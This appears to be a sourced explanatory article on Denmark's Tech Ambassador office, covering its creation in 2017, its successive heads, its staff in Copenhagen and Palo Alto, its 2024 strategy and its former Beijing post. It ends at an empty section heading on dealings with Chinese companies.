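# The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador in Copenhagen, Silicon Valley and Beijing

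## What is the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, and who runs it?

The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador is the part of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs that deals with technology companies and takes part in international talks about technology. The Tech Ambassador, who leads it, represents the Danish government to companies such as Google and Microsoft, much as other ambassadors represent it to France or Japan. Denmark was the first country to create such a post, in 2017, according to the ministry's page *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, which describes the office as of 2026. Under the policy behind the post, which the ministry calls TechPlomacy, Danish diplomats are meant to treat technology as part of foreign and security policy.

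In 2026 the office works from Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. Older descriptions also list Beijing, where the office opened a post inside the Danish embassy in 2018. The latest organisation chart, dated 21 August 2026, lists Louise Lund Henneberg, a career diplomat, as acting head.

### An ambassador to an industry

The Tech Ambassador has a global mandate, meaning authority to act for Denmark on technology in any country, and may deal with company executives, officials or campaigners. An ordinary ambassador represents one government to another, and under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that governs embassies, the receiving state must first agree to accept the person. The Tech Ambassador has no receiving state in this sense. Some of the staff live in California, where they deal mainly with companies rather than the US government.

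The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark divides the office's work into two parts. "Like any embassy", the office talks directly with companies, raises issues and complaints on the government's behalf and builds relationships. It also uses ordinary diplomacy to influence technology policy in the EU, NATO and the UN and through agreements with individual governments. Casper Klynge, the first ambassador, similarly said in June 2017, in SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017), that Denmark would continue traditional diplomacy with countries and organisations and add direct ties with companies.

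The office is only partly comparable to an embassy. A foreign ministry has good reason to receive another country's ambassador, because it wants the same treatment for its own ambassador in the other capital. A company has no such reason, and Klynge seems to have run into this problem. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* reports that he told the newspaper Politiken he had found it difficult to get into meaningful discussions with the technology companies. His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, was more positive some years later, when she moved her seat from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen. She said in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that the dialogue with the big American companies had reached "a level of maturity" and that her team in California could handle the daily work.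 Access may well have improved between the two remarks, but hers comes from a press release justifying the move, and it gives no example of something a company did differently because Denmark asked.

Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, told Euronews in spring 2024 that Denmark cannot negotiate rules on artificial intelligence with tech companies because that job belongs to the European Union. He made an exception for cybersecurity, which he said the EU's Lisbon Treaty leaves to the member states. His main point holds, but the exception is less clear-cut than he suggested, since the EU has passed cybersecurity laws, including the NIS2 directive of 2022. The ambassador can object, persuade, report back to Denmark, and use what the office learns to inform Denmark's position in Brussels. Much of a Danish diplomat's influence with large companies probably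 comes from that role in shaping Denmark's position in Brussels.

DiploFoundation counted 63 countries with representatives in Silicon Valley in 2023, including 24 of the EU's 27 members. Kurbalija said most use a technology section in their San Francisco consulate, while Japan works through a trade organisation and Switzerland through Swissnex, an arm of its education and research ministry that arranges scientific exchanges. Denmark's office stands out for being openly political. Meldgaard told Euronews that multinational companies "have influence over geopolitics" and that Denmark therefore needed constructive engagement with them.

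### Why the government wanted one

In January 2017, Foreign Minister Anders Samuelsen announced the plan to appoint a tech ambassador. The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017) repeats his statement at the time that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries". Foreign reporters treated the plan as a story about California. In Fortune, Vanian's *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'* (2017) said that countries were starting to treat technology companies like nation states.

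Samuelsen made a broader case for the post in a HuffPost article written before he had chosen anyone to fill it. He argued that digitisation was changing Denmark's politics, economy and ethics, and that the country could not deal with it "in a black box", cut off from what was happening elsewhere. He also thought Denmark had something to offer, because it had come first in the European Commission's 2016 index of digital economies, which he counted as a form of soft power. But he admitted that too many Danish companies had yet to digitise, that the country was short of IT specialists, and that it ran a deficit in online trade.

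Samuelsen also pointed out that some technology companies had market values above the GDP of most nations. The comparison is loose, because market value is a stock of wealth and GDP is one year's output. But if a company's decisions affect Danish schools, hospitals and elections, the government has grounds to talk to it whatever its market value. He expected both agreements and disagreements with the companies, as with any foreign government, and thought both were "good reasons for dialogue".

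According to the article, Samuelsen wanted the whole embassy network to work on technology, with embassies as "satellite outposts" sending home information to inform policy on cyber threats, drones, energy, health care and many other areas. The ambassador would lead this effort, with funding both at headquarters and abroad. Samuelsen listed Alibaba alongside Google, Facebook and Apple, and Shenzhen alongside Silicon Valley, so the plan covered China before the office had any staff. The post he had in mind was therefore broader than the "Silicon Valley ambassador" of the headlines.

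### The unit's place in the ministry

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark calls the office TECH internally. On the ministry's organisation chart dated 21 August 2026, TECH reports to Lotte Machon, the State Secretary for Foreign Policy. Machon is also responsible for security policy, economic security, the European neighbourhood, the Middle East and North Africa, and a department for Asia, Oceania, Latin America and the Caribbean. The department for the Arctic, North America and Nordic cooperation reports to Jakob Nymann-Lindegren, the State Secretary for European Affairs and the Arctic.

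The ministry put the unit among the people who work on security, which fits the official line that technology is a foreign and security policy issue. Export promotion, innovation and the agency that attracts foreign investors belong to a third state secretary, Susanne Hyldelund, who is responsible for trade and investments. Her area would have been the natural place for the unit if the ministry had seen the Tech Ambassador mainly as a way to sell Danish software or bring data centres to Jutland. The unit already had the same place on the chart of 19 January 2024 from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, so the arrangement is at least two and a half years old.

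Sharing a state secretary with the Asia department doesn't show that the office is closer to China than to the United States. North America shares a department with the Arctic and the Nordic countries, and Greenland is a likelier reason for that than technology companies such as Google. The office also constantly has to work across the state secretaries' areas. It works in the EU and the UN, but Nymann-Lindegren is responsible for EU coordination and the State Secretary for Development Policy is responsible for multilateral cooperation.

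A chart of this kind shows who reports to whom in Copenhagen. It leaves out the embassies, Silicon Valley, staff numbers and budgets. It also doesn't show how often the Tech Ambassador's staff talk to the Asia department or the embassy in Beijing.

### The 2024 strategy

The office's current instructions come from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), which the ministry published in May of that year. It has four priorities:

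- **Geopolitical engagement with the tech industry.** Denmark wants a direct dialogue with the companies, in which it presses them on privacy, the protection of children and disinformation. Support for Europe's own technology sector and for Danish strengths abroad comes under the same heading.
- **Responsible governance for new and critical technologies.** Artificial intelligence and quantum technology come first here, and the office is to follow newer trends early enough for Denmark to have a say.
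- **Security political cooperation on technology.** This covers work with NATO, the EU and the cybersecurity industry, and diplomacy about cyber threats.
- **Global norms and partnerships.** The aims are a stronger EU voice in technology policy, digital rights, and closer ties with other countries, with Brazil, India and Kenya as examples.

According to the strategy, Danish tech diplomacy "cannot be reduced to a single embassy or office", because trade, development, security and investment policy all play a part in it. The strategy reserves one role for tech diplomacy, serving as the government's liaison to the global technology industry. Its priorities are broad and have few deadlines or measurable targets, so a reader cannot tell what the office would drop if it were short of staff.

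The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's 2026 web page, *Current priorities*, lists the same four headings, slightly reworded. When the strategy came out, Euronews reported that it set priorities until 2026 and replaced a first strategy from 2021 with three themes: the companies' social responsibility, democracy and security. If that end date is right, the strategy is running out while the office has no permanent head.

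### The heads of the office since 2017

The ministry named Casper Klynge as the first Tech Ambassador on 26 May 2017. He was then Denmark's ambassador to Indonesia, The Local reported. Klynge left at the end of February 2020 for a job with Microsoft, one of the three companies Samuelsen had named when he explained why Denmark needed a tech ambassador.

The post was then vacant for about six months. The Copenhagen Post, which reported the choice of a successor on 24 August 2020, does not name anyone who ran the office in between. The new ambassador was Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, who now goes by Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard; documents about the office use both names. At 33 she became the youngest ambassador in Danish history. She came from outside the foreign service, having spent three years at the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, and before that having been a political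 adviser in the Danish parliament. Jeppe Kofod, by then foreign minister, wanted a new strategy and "a relaunch of the tech initiative", with clearer goals. That reads like an admission that the first round had fallen short, and it fits what Klynge had said about his talks with the companies.

She was based in Silicon Valley, but the Danish embassy in Beijing introduced her to its audience the next day, 25 August. The embassy expected to work closely with her and hoped to welcome her to China as soon as possible, according to ScandAsia (2020).

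Ditte Bjerregaard was acting Tech Ambassador for part of Meldgaard's time in the post, but the exact dates are unclear. The IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, from a digital security conference in Vienna, and *Ditte Bjerregaard*, on the OECD's website for AI policy, both give her that title. Neither is dated, though the OECD profile was online by May 2025, and neither gives the reason for her acting role or its length. Bjerregaard had joined the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark in 2007 and had been deputy tech ambassador for two years, during which she helped to set up the ministry's International Quantum Hub, a team for cooperation with other countries on quantum technology. Her period as acting ambassador had ended by 4 June 2026, when the ministry's chart showed Meldgaard as head of the unit.

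The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's chart dated 5 August 2026 still lists Meldgaard as head of the TECH unit. The chart dated 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head.

Henneberg came from within the office. V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*, a speaker biography online by April 2026 for a Danish security event, lists her as acting deputy director and a former leader of the International Quantum Hub. She had earlier served at Denmark's representation to the EU. Both acting heads whose names are public had therefore worked on quantum technology before they took over.

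Meldgaard also went into quantum technology. On 7 September 2026, Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) introduced her as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum company. Her World Economic Forum profile, *Anne Marie Meldgaard*, gives the same title. It is unclear when she left the ministry, because a copy of that profile dated April 2026 already lists the new job, months before the ministry removed her name from its charts. The date on the copy may be wrong.

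Readers who look her up will find conflicting answers for a while. The World Economic Forum lists her new job title but still prints an old biography below it, which describes her as Denmark's Tech Ambassador, with a team in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. V2 Security's event page, *Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard*, still listed her as ambassador after the chart of 21 August came out. The official biography, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Meet the Ambassador*, also did in July 2026, when this was correct. The dated charts are the better guide to who runs the office.

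By early December 2026 the ministry did not appear to have announced a permanent successor.

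## How are staff and tasks divided between Copenhagen and Silicon Valley?

The Copenhagen staff work inside the Foreign Ministry at Asiatisk Plads 2, and the California staff work at 299 California Avenue in Palo Alto, within walking distance of Stanford University. The *Contact* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador listed only these two addresses in June 2026.

Broadly, staff in Palo Alto talk to the technology companies and report home, while those in Copenhagen deal with ministers, other Danish authorities, the EU and foreign governments. This division is not strict. The ambassador kept meeting the companies after moving from Palo Alto to Copenhagen in 2023. The ministry does not seem to have published a formal division of tasks, so job notices and staff biographies give the best idea of who does what.

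### How many people work at each site

Kristin Eggeling, who studies diplomacy, visited the Palo Alto office in spring 2024 and reported a staff of five diplomats and two interns. Her account, the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Fieldnotes from the Bay*, appears to give the only public, dated headcount for either site. It does not make clear whether the five include the ambassador, who Eggeling says split her time between Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. Some of the five may also not be diplomats in the strict sense, because the office hires some of its Palo Alto advisers on fixed-term contracts.

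Staff told Eggeling that the office began in 2017, when the ministry moved diplomats into the premises of the Danish Chamber of Commerce. A Mountain View Voice reporter who visited the following year noticed a foosball table near framed photographs of the Danish monarchs and thought the office could pass for a start-up (*Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, 2018). By 2024, visitors needed a government ID card or an invitation to get in.

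There does not seem to be a public staff count for Copenhagen. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Organisation chart* page describes a team in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen, but its text has no names or numbers. The office's budget is just as hard to find. The summary table in the Danish Ministry of Finance's *Forslag til finanslov for finansåret 2027*, the government's budget bill for 2027, gives only totals for broad headings, such as planned spending of about DKK 22.9 billion for the whole Foreign Ministry. Outsiders therefore can't tell which site is larger, or whether the balance changed after the ambassador moved.

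A larger number is sometimes given for Silicon Valley, but the "over 15 dedicated advisors" in Innovation Centre Denmark's *Meet the team* work for a separate Danish network that helps companies and researchers, not for the Tech Ambassador.

### What the Palo Alto advisers and interns do

The advisers follow a group of companies or a subject, get to know the people involved and write reports for Copenhagen. Two job notices, three years apart, describe the work.

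*Cyber and Tech Advisor to the Danish Tech Ambassador* (2023), a job advert from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, offered a one-year contract that the office could extend. The adviser would cover cyberattacks, hybrid threats and the effect of new technology on the war in Ukraine. Duties included building a network among cyber and technology companies, think tanks and academics, writing diplomatic cables in Danish, and organising meetings and ministerial visits. The adviser would report to both the ambassador in Copenhagen and the deputy ambassador in Silicon Valley, and would also work with a cyber coordinator in Copenhagen.

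Copenhagen is normally nine hours ahead of California. When an adviser in Palo Alto starts work at eight in the morning, it is already five in the afternoon for the ambassador, so the office almost has to have a deputy there.

The second notice, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Job Opening*, advertised a two-year post with a deadline of 14 September 2026. This adviser would cover online platforms and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The portfolio includes online safety, artificial intelligence, data centres and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Professional Danish was required in 2023 but was now an advantage, as was Norwegian or Swedish. Both jobs required a Danish security clearance.

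These may be two different positions, so the change of subject doesn't prove that the office has turned from cyber threats to platforms. Four of the six duties in the 2026 notice are analysis, such as monitoring the companies, following American and European regulation, and judging what these mean for national security. Only one is building relationships with companies, policymakers and experts, and the last is helping with high-level visits. An adviser with these duties resembles the political officer in an ordinary embassy, who spends much of the week finding things out and writing them down. That seems a sensible use of a small team.

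Students do a good deal of the supporting work. The office advertises jobs in both countries but internships only in Silicon Valley, according to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Join the team* page. In April 2026 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador* page offered two:

- A political intern, who analyses technology trends, drafts material for reports and helps to prepare visits and consultations.
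- A communications intern, who writes and designs material for the website and LinkedIn, and also helps with research and meetings.

The two internships, one political and one in communications, match the two interns Eggeling counted. By November 2026, the *Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador* page from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark described only the six-month political internship. The ministry may have cut the communications internship or may not have been filling it in that round. On the same page, it promised interns "real responsibility from day one" in a small team, along with practical support at events and delegation visits.

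### Career diplomats and technical specialists

The *Team* page of Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists career diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs, security professionals and students. The ministry's general description of tech diplomacy, as it appeared online in May 2026, omits entrepreneurs and students and adds policy experts. The *Team* list is probably older, since its page still names Beijing as a location. Neither source gives the number of people in each group.

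Career diplomats, including former acting ambassador Ditte Bjerregaard, have held several of the senior posts. According to her conference profile, *Ditte Bjerregaard*, she was Denmark's first representative in Greenland, worked in the prime minister's office, and served in Nepal and Afghanistan. She also led a team in the ministry on investment screening, export controls and the Arctic. Investment screening and export controls are two of the main ways governments keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, so she knew the security side of the subject before she joined the office.

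In 2026 Tekna, a Norwegian association for scientists and engineers, introduced Bjerregaard as deputy ambassador, with three years in the leadership of the ministry's "Tech Department". But the Palo Alto notice of September 2026 lists a different deputy ambassador, Marie Dørup Olesen, as the contact. The office may have a deputy at each site, or Olesen may have succeeded Bjerregaard.

A diplomat who changes post every few years probably cannot judge whether a company's claims about a new chip are plausible. Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledged this gap in its *Strategy for Tech Diplomacy* (2024) and planned to recruit outside experts, including one specialist in quantum technology and one in artificial intelligence. It has filled the quantum post. The OECD's speaker profile *Sofie Lindskov Hansen* describes her as the Tech Ambassador's chief quantum expert, with a doctorate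 in quantum physics from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and experience in industry. It is unclear whether the ministry has found its specialist in artificial intelligence.

The ministry doesn't explain what its "security professionals" do. The closest thing to a description is the 2023 cyber adviser job, which required three years of relevant experience in technology, security, policy or international relations, so applicants didn't need to have worked in security.

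### The International Quantum Hub

The clearest example of work run from headquarters is the International Quantum Hub, a team that Bjerregaard helped to set up. Denmark's national quantum strategy provided for the hub. Quantum technology covers computers, sensors and communication systems that use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales. Governments care about it partly because a future quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

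The hub is meant to bring together what various Danish authorities were already doing abroad, according to the *International Quantum Hub* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador. It works mainly through memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements between two governments that are usually not legally binding. Denmark's memoranda on quantum technology cover research, commercial use, security and the exchange of policy ideas. The hub also works through the EU and with the other Nordic countries, whose heads of government issued a joint statement on quantum technology in May 2025. It is unclear how much the hub had to do with that statement.

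Some of the cooperation is older than the hub. Denmark signed a quantum agreement with the United States in 2022 and helped draw up principles for cooperation among 13 countries. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted the new team to follow this up with "concrete results" and to attract foreign companies to Denmark.

The hub's two aims can conflict. Danish researchers and companies need foreign partners, money and customers, because no country of Denmark's size can develop the technology alone. But the ministry also wants to stop unauthorised transfers of it, which means turning some partners away. Those decisions involve several Danish authorities, and the people who have to agree on them are mostly in Copenhagen, as are many of the scientists. An office in Palo Alto could help with American companies, but it would be a poor place to coordinate the rest.

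### The ambassador's move to Copenhagen

The first two ambassadors lived in California. The Local reported at the start that the ambassador would work from Silicon Valley, with staff both there and at Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry later announced that the ambassador would move to Copenhagen on 1 August, but did not give the year.

The ambassador's base moved from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen in 2023. In April, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, then ambassador, still gave Silicon Valley as her base in a podcast interview, Hendrix's *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (2023). She was already based in Copenhagen according to the cyber adviser notice, which had a deadline of 11 September 2023. According to the announcement, a new strategy was also due "later this year", but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Strategi for teknologisk diplomati* is from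 March 2024, and the English version followed in May.

Lars Løkke Rasmussen, then foreign minister, gave the EU as the first reason for the move, saying that technology played "an ever-growing role" there. The ministry also wanted the ambassador to spend more time on the Nordic countries, Asia, the Indo-Pacific, Africa and international organisations. It argued that war in Europe and rivalry between the great powers had made technology a security question everywhere, well beyond the activities of companies on the American West Coast.

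The team stayed in Palo Alto and kept responsibility for daily relations with the companies. Meldgaard was to visit regularly. The office also continued to take part in the annual Cyber and Tech Retreat in Silicon Valley, a meeting of ambassadors and companies that Denmark organises with Australia and that draws more than 30 countries.

### Was it a good trade?

The case for Copenhagen rests largely on Denmark's role in writing the EU rules that Google and Meta have to follow. An ambassador in the same building as the foreign minister can brief him before a meeting in Brussels, or go there herself and return the same day. From Palo Alto, she would have had to join a 9 a.m. meeting in Brussels by video at midnight. Denmark was also due to hold the EU presidency in the second half of 2025, when its ministers would chair most meetings of the member states, and the 2024 strategy gave priority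 to European technology in the run-up.

Living in Copenhagen also puts the ambassador closer to parliament. Folketinget's *Dagsorden* (2024) lists her and the foreign minister on the agenda for the 8 February 2024 meeting of the parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT, where they were to explain Danish tech diplomacy and its strategy. Living nearby meant she could attend such meetings often, rather than flying in for just one, and could also join less formal conversations that never reach an agenda.

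The main disadvantage is that no one of ambassadorial rank lives near the companies' headquarters. Executives who would meet an ambassador may send someone more junior to meet a deputy. An ambassador who lives nearby can also accept invitations at short notice and meet people at dinners and school gates whom a busy visitor would not. These disadvantages are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them. Casper Klynge, the first ambassador, still had problems with access when he lived in California.

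Physical distance may matter less than it did in 2017. Ittelson and Rauchbauer's *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, published in May 2023, three months before the move, drew on interviews with 37 tech diplomats and company representatives. It found that contact between governments and companies had shifted towards online communication and spread to more locations. Ittelson and Rauchbauer still considered it essential to understand what was happening on the ground. Denmark's arrangement more or less fits both points, since the ambassador left but the staff who watch the companies stayed.

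The EU's office in San Francisco, which the ministry mentioned as a partner when it announced the move, is a limited substitute for Denmark's own team. When Eggeling visited in 2024, the EU staff were travelling mainly to Sacramento, the state capital, to discuss digital laws with Californian legislators, and were not visiting the companies' headquarters. Denmark still needed its own team if it wanted regular contact with the companies.

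Meldgaard answered that an experienced team could handle it. In December 2023, Zenia Stampe, a member of parliament, asked how the ambassador's work with the technology giants was going. Rasmussen (2023) replied in *URU alm. del* that the ministry's presence in Silicon Valley secured a continuous dialogue, and that the ambassador regularly met company representatives and raised specific Danish cases with them. He did not name a company or a case, or give the number of meetings before and after August, which would show whether the companies took Denmark less seriously once its ambassador had left.

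On balance, the move looks reasonable. By 2026 even the Palo Alto adviser's job included following the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, so the work in California had become partly about decisions made in Brussels. But the arrangement depends on a strong deputy in Palo Alto and an ambassador who actually visits, and the ministry publishes too little for outsiders to check either.

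## How does the office work with Danish embassies, and what became of its Beijing post?

The office has only a handful of people in California, so it depends on colleagues elsewhere in Denmark's network abroad. Embassies handle relations with states, Innovation Centre Denmark helps companies and researchers, and the Tech Ambassador's office handles political talks with the technology industry.

From 2018 the office went further in Beijing and put its own staff in the Danish embassy there. That post probably no longer exists. The ministry has dropped it from most descriptions of the office, apparently without announcing its closure.

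### Who does what abroad

The Danish Embassy in Beijing's 2026 web page, *The Embassy of the Kingdom of Denmark in Beijing*, lists fairly typical embassy work: looking after relations between the two states, helping Danish commercial interests, making Denmark better known in China, and providing visas and consular help.

Innovation Centre Denmark belongs partly to the Ministry of Higher Education and Science, which set up the centres with the Foreign Ministry to strengthen Danish research, innovation and higher education. In 2018 the network covered Boston, Munich, New Delhi and Bangalore, São Paulo, Seoul, Shanghai and Silicon Valley, according to Innovation Centre Denmark's *Sino-Danish Blockchain Experts’ Dialogue* (2018), a report on a study trip.

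A Danish professor looking for a foreign laboratory to work with would therefore go to an innovation centre. If the government wanted to complain to Meta about how Instagram treats children, the Tech Ambassador's office would do it. A complaint about American export controls on chips would normally go through the embassy in Washington, because only the US government can change them.

The boundaries were looser at the start. Denmark had run an innovation centre in Palo Alto since 2006, so Casper Klynge arrived in a town where it already had a technology network. Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador* describes the Danish consulate general there as part of a strategy to approach technology hubs through the innovation centres. The same article quotes an account of Klynge "trying to encourage investment into Denmark from the West Coast tech companies". Trade officials normally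 do this work, but the office's original remit included export and investment promotion, according to its *What is TechPlomacy?*, an older page still online in 2026.

There is a good argument for keeping trade and investment work separate from tech diplomacy, because an ambassador who asks Google to build a data centre is then in a weaker position to complain about its privacy practices. The companies that Ittelson and Rauchbauer interviewed also saw the two as separate. They had trouble working out whom to contact in most governments, and attributed part of the Danish model's success to its having one "face" and one point of contact.

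Under the 2024 strategy, Denmark's foreign ministry expects the Silicon Valley team to work with Danish missions and innovation centres around the world to collect knowledge about new technologies. The ministry doesn't explain who chooses the subjects, or what happens when an embassy is too busy to help. Switzerland has a more definite arrangement, in which its digital ambassador in Bern can draw on a network of more than 30 Swiss missions, called "Digital Knots". The Swiss embassy in Washington mainly covers regulation, while the consulate in San Francisco talks to companies. Denmark does not seem to have published anything comparable.

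### Washington, Brussels and Geneva

It is unclear how the office and the Danish embassy in Washington share their work. Ittelson and Rauchbauer found that diplomats in the Bay Area sometimes went through their embassies to reach the right person in a company, and that as a result companies had become very active in dealing with embassies in Washington. This finding covers many countries, so it shows only what a Danish diplomat might do.

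The office has worked on projects that involved the US government. In the run-up to the American Summit for Democracy in 2021, Denmark launched Tech for Democracy, which brought together more than 200 governments, companies and civil society groups. The 2024 strategy also promised regular talks on cyber threats with the United States, Britain and Ukraine. An embassy would normally help with both, but the ministry doesn't describe the Washington embassy's role in either.

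Ittelson and Rauchbauer also raise the awkward question of whether a country can have two ambassadors in the same foreign country. Denmark had two in the United States until 2023, when the Tech Ambassador moved to Copenhagen. The ministry did not give this as a reason for the move, though the move may have made the embassy's work easier.

There is better evidence of work through the EU. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark credits its tech diplomats with leading the effort to give the EU its own digital diplomacy, which all 27 member states supported. The Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted conclusions on digital diplomacy in July 2022. The launch included a decision to open an EU office in San Francisco, which the Irish consulate there has hosted since September 2022. In *Democracy*, its page of results for 2021 to 2023, the office also takes credit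 for "concrete policy proposals" for an EU foreign policy on technology.

Proposals like these normally go through Denmark's representation in Brussels, whose diplomats negotiate with the other member states. Because the ministry reports the outcome as a success for tech diplomacy as a whole, outsiders can't tell how much the Tech Ambassador's own staff contributed.

The UN's human rights work in Geneva gives the clearest example of what the office can add. According to Ittelson and Rauchbauer, Denmark and other countries put new technology's effects on human rights on the agenda of the UN Human Rights Council. The Tech Ambassador's office then helped the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights start talks with Bay Area companies about the risks of online platforms. Diplomats in Geneva can negotiate a resolution but are unlikely to know whom to call at a social media company, while the office's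 staff in Palo Alto probably do. It is unclear whether any company changed its practices after these talks.

The ministry also planned to use its contacts in California to improve relations with other governments. It would offer selected partner countries short fellowships in Silicon Valley, and the Danish embassies in those countries would be well placed to find candidates.

### How the Beijing post began

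Ida Jeng is the only member of the Beijing staff whose name is easy to find. Globalnyt, a Danish news site, reported her Facebook announcement that she would be a senior tech adviser to Klynge and would move to Beijing on 29 January 2018. She was to "spearhead our TechPlomacy activities in Asia", so her job covered more than China.

Jeng came from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, where she ran a data laboratory in Nairobi that covered 25 countries in eastern and southern Africa. She was earlier a director at Refunite, an organisation that helps refugees find missing relatives by mobile phone. Her published biography mentions no previous work in China. The office seems to have wanted someone who knew technology and international organisations and could rely on the embassy for knowledge of China.

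Klynge opened the Beijing post in February 2018, during a four-day visit with his deputy, Nikolaj Juncher Wædegaard. In ScandAsia's *Denmark’s Tech Ambassador opened Beijing office*, he called the move "only a natural step", because Chinese companies had become some of the most advanced in artificial intelligence and cloud computing. The Danish ambassador to China, A. Carsten Damsgaard, welcomed the new staff as "an integrated part of our efforts to promote Danish interests in China".

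The Beijing post was therefore quite different from the Palo Alto office, which has its own premises more than 3,000 kilometres from the embassy in Washington. Klynge wrote after the visit that the line between the public and private sectors was less strict in China. If so, the embassy was a sensible place for the post, because talks with a large Chinese company could soon involve the Chinese state. But Jeng and her colleagues may have had less freedom than the staff in California, because the embassy also had to protect Danish trade and relations with the Chinese government.

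### The Beijing post and the Shanghai innovation centre

The staff in Beijing worked for the Tech Ambassador, but some accounts confuse their post with Innovation Centre Denmark's office in Shanghai. FST Government, an Australian outlet on public-sector technology, reported in the introduction to a 2021 interview that Denmark had set up "Innovation Centres" in both cities within a year of creating the Tech Ambassador role. The innovation network's own 2018 list includes Shanghai but not Beijing.

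In November 2018, the Tech Ambassador's office worked with the Shanghai centre on a study trip about blockchain, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. From 13 to 17 November, two Danish companies, Coinify and Blockshipping, and four professors from Danish universities met local officials, researchers and start-ups in Shanghai and Suzhou, and took part in a financial technology conference in Hangzhou. Innovation Centre Denmark lists the office as a co-organiser, along with the IT University of Copenhagen and Invest in Denmark, the agency that attracts foreign investors.

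The programme suggests that the Shanghai centre did most of the work for the trip. All three contacts in the report were its employees, and the programme does not identify any speaker as a member of the Tech Ambassador's staff. The professors noticed that the trip had little politics in it. Roman Beck and Boris Düdder recommended bringing politicians next time. Chee-Wee Tan would have liked to meet national bodies such as the People's Bank of China, the central bank, which was testing blockchain itself. Staff at an embassy in Beijing would have been well placed to ask for such a meeting, but it is unclear whether anyone tried.

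### Who worked there, and for whom?

It is unclear when Jeng left or who followed. The number of staff is also uncertain. Damsgaard welcomed "colleagues" in 2018, and Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran the Shanghai centre, told FST Government in the 2021 interview that the ambassador had "representatives in Beijing within the Danish embassy". The plurals suggest at least two people, though either man may have been speaking loosely.

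Hoxer is a good source because he said he worked with these representatives. But he then, puzzlingly, described himself and them as heads of their "respective" innovation centres. He may have misspoken, or the magazine may have edited his answer badly. Or the person in Beijing may have taken on some innovation work by then, which would explain the confusion in the magazine's introduction.

The ministry doesn't seem to have published a reporting line for the post. Jeng described herself as an adviser to Klynge who would work for his office, so she presumably reported to him or his deputy. Embassy staff normally also answer to the ambassador there on matters such as security and contact with the host government, so she may have had two bosses. The one in California was hard to reach because 9 a.m. in Beijing is 5 p.m. the previous day in Palo Alto in winter.

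### Does the post still exist?

The evidence for the Beijing post is fairly consistent up to 2021. Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) says the February 2021 strategy provided for teams in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, and Hoxer's interview is from the same year. Ittelson and Rauchbauer still counted three offices in May 2023, but they may have taken this from the ministry's own description.

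The 2024 strategy discusses Silicon Valley at length but does not mention an office in Beijing. This is stronger evidence than most of the web pages, because a ministry usually takes more care over a strategy than over its website. By October 2024, the introduction to the "Team" page of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark listed staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, but the link below it mentioned team members only in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen.

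The contradiction remained in 2026. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs named two offices in its general description of tech diplomacy, and the Tech Ambassador's office listed the same two on its contact page. But the ministry's "Team" introduction still included Beijing, in the same words as in 2024.

Most likely, nobody updated the "Team" page. Elsewhere, someone did remove Beijing from existing text. The office's *The TechPlomacy Approach* repeats most of the older *What is TechPlomacy?* page word for word, but has "two time zones" instead of three. The ambassador's biography changed in the same way. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page for Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard describes her team as having a "physical presence in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing", while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark uses the same phrase without Beijing.

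The date the office dropped Beijing is less clear. *The TechPlomacy Approach* has a photograph of Jeppe Kofod with a caption that calls him foreign minister, a job he left in December 2022. If the text is as old as the caption, the office had already dropped Beijing by then, several months before Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted it. But the office could have changed the text later and kept the photograph.

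The post appears to have ended between Hoxer's interview in 2021 and the new strategy in May 2024. The ministry does not appear to have announced a closing date or a reason. A post like this has no building of its own, so it can end without public notice when an adviser's contract runs out and the ministry doesn't hire a replacement.

The reasons are unconfirmed, but travel restrictions may have contributed. Hoxer said in 2021 that they were keeping Danish companies and universities out of China, which would have left a small technology team with fewer visitors and meetings. The ministry also wanted the ambassador to spend more time on Asia after the move to Copenhagen, so it may have decided to cover China from there.

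Some of the embassy's diplomats may well still follow Chinese technology, since it matters to trade and foreign policy. The embassy's list of tasks is too general to show whether this is anyone's main job.

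## How do its dealings with Chinese companies and authorities differ from those with American companies?

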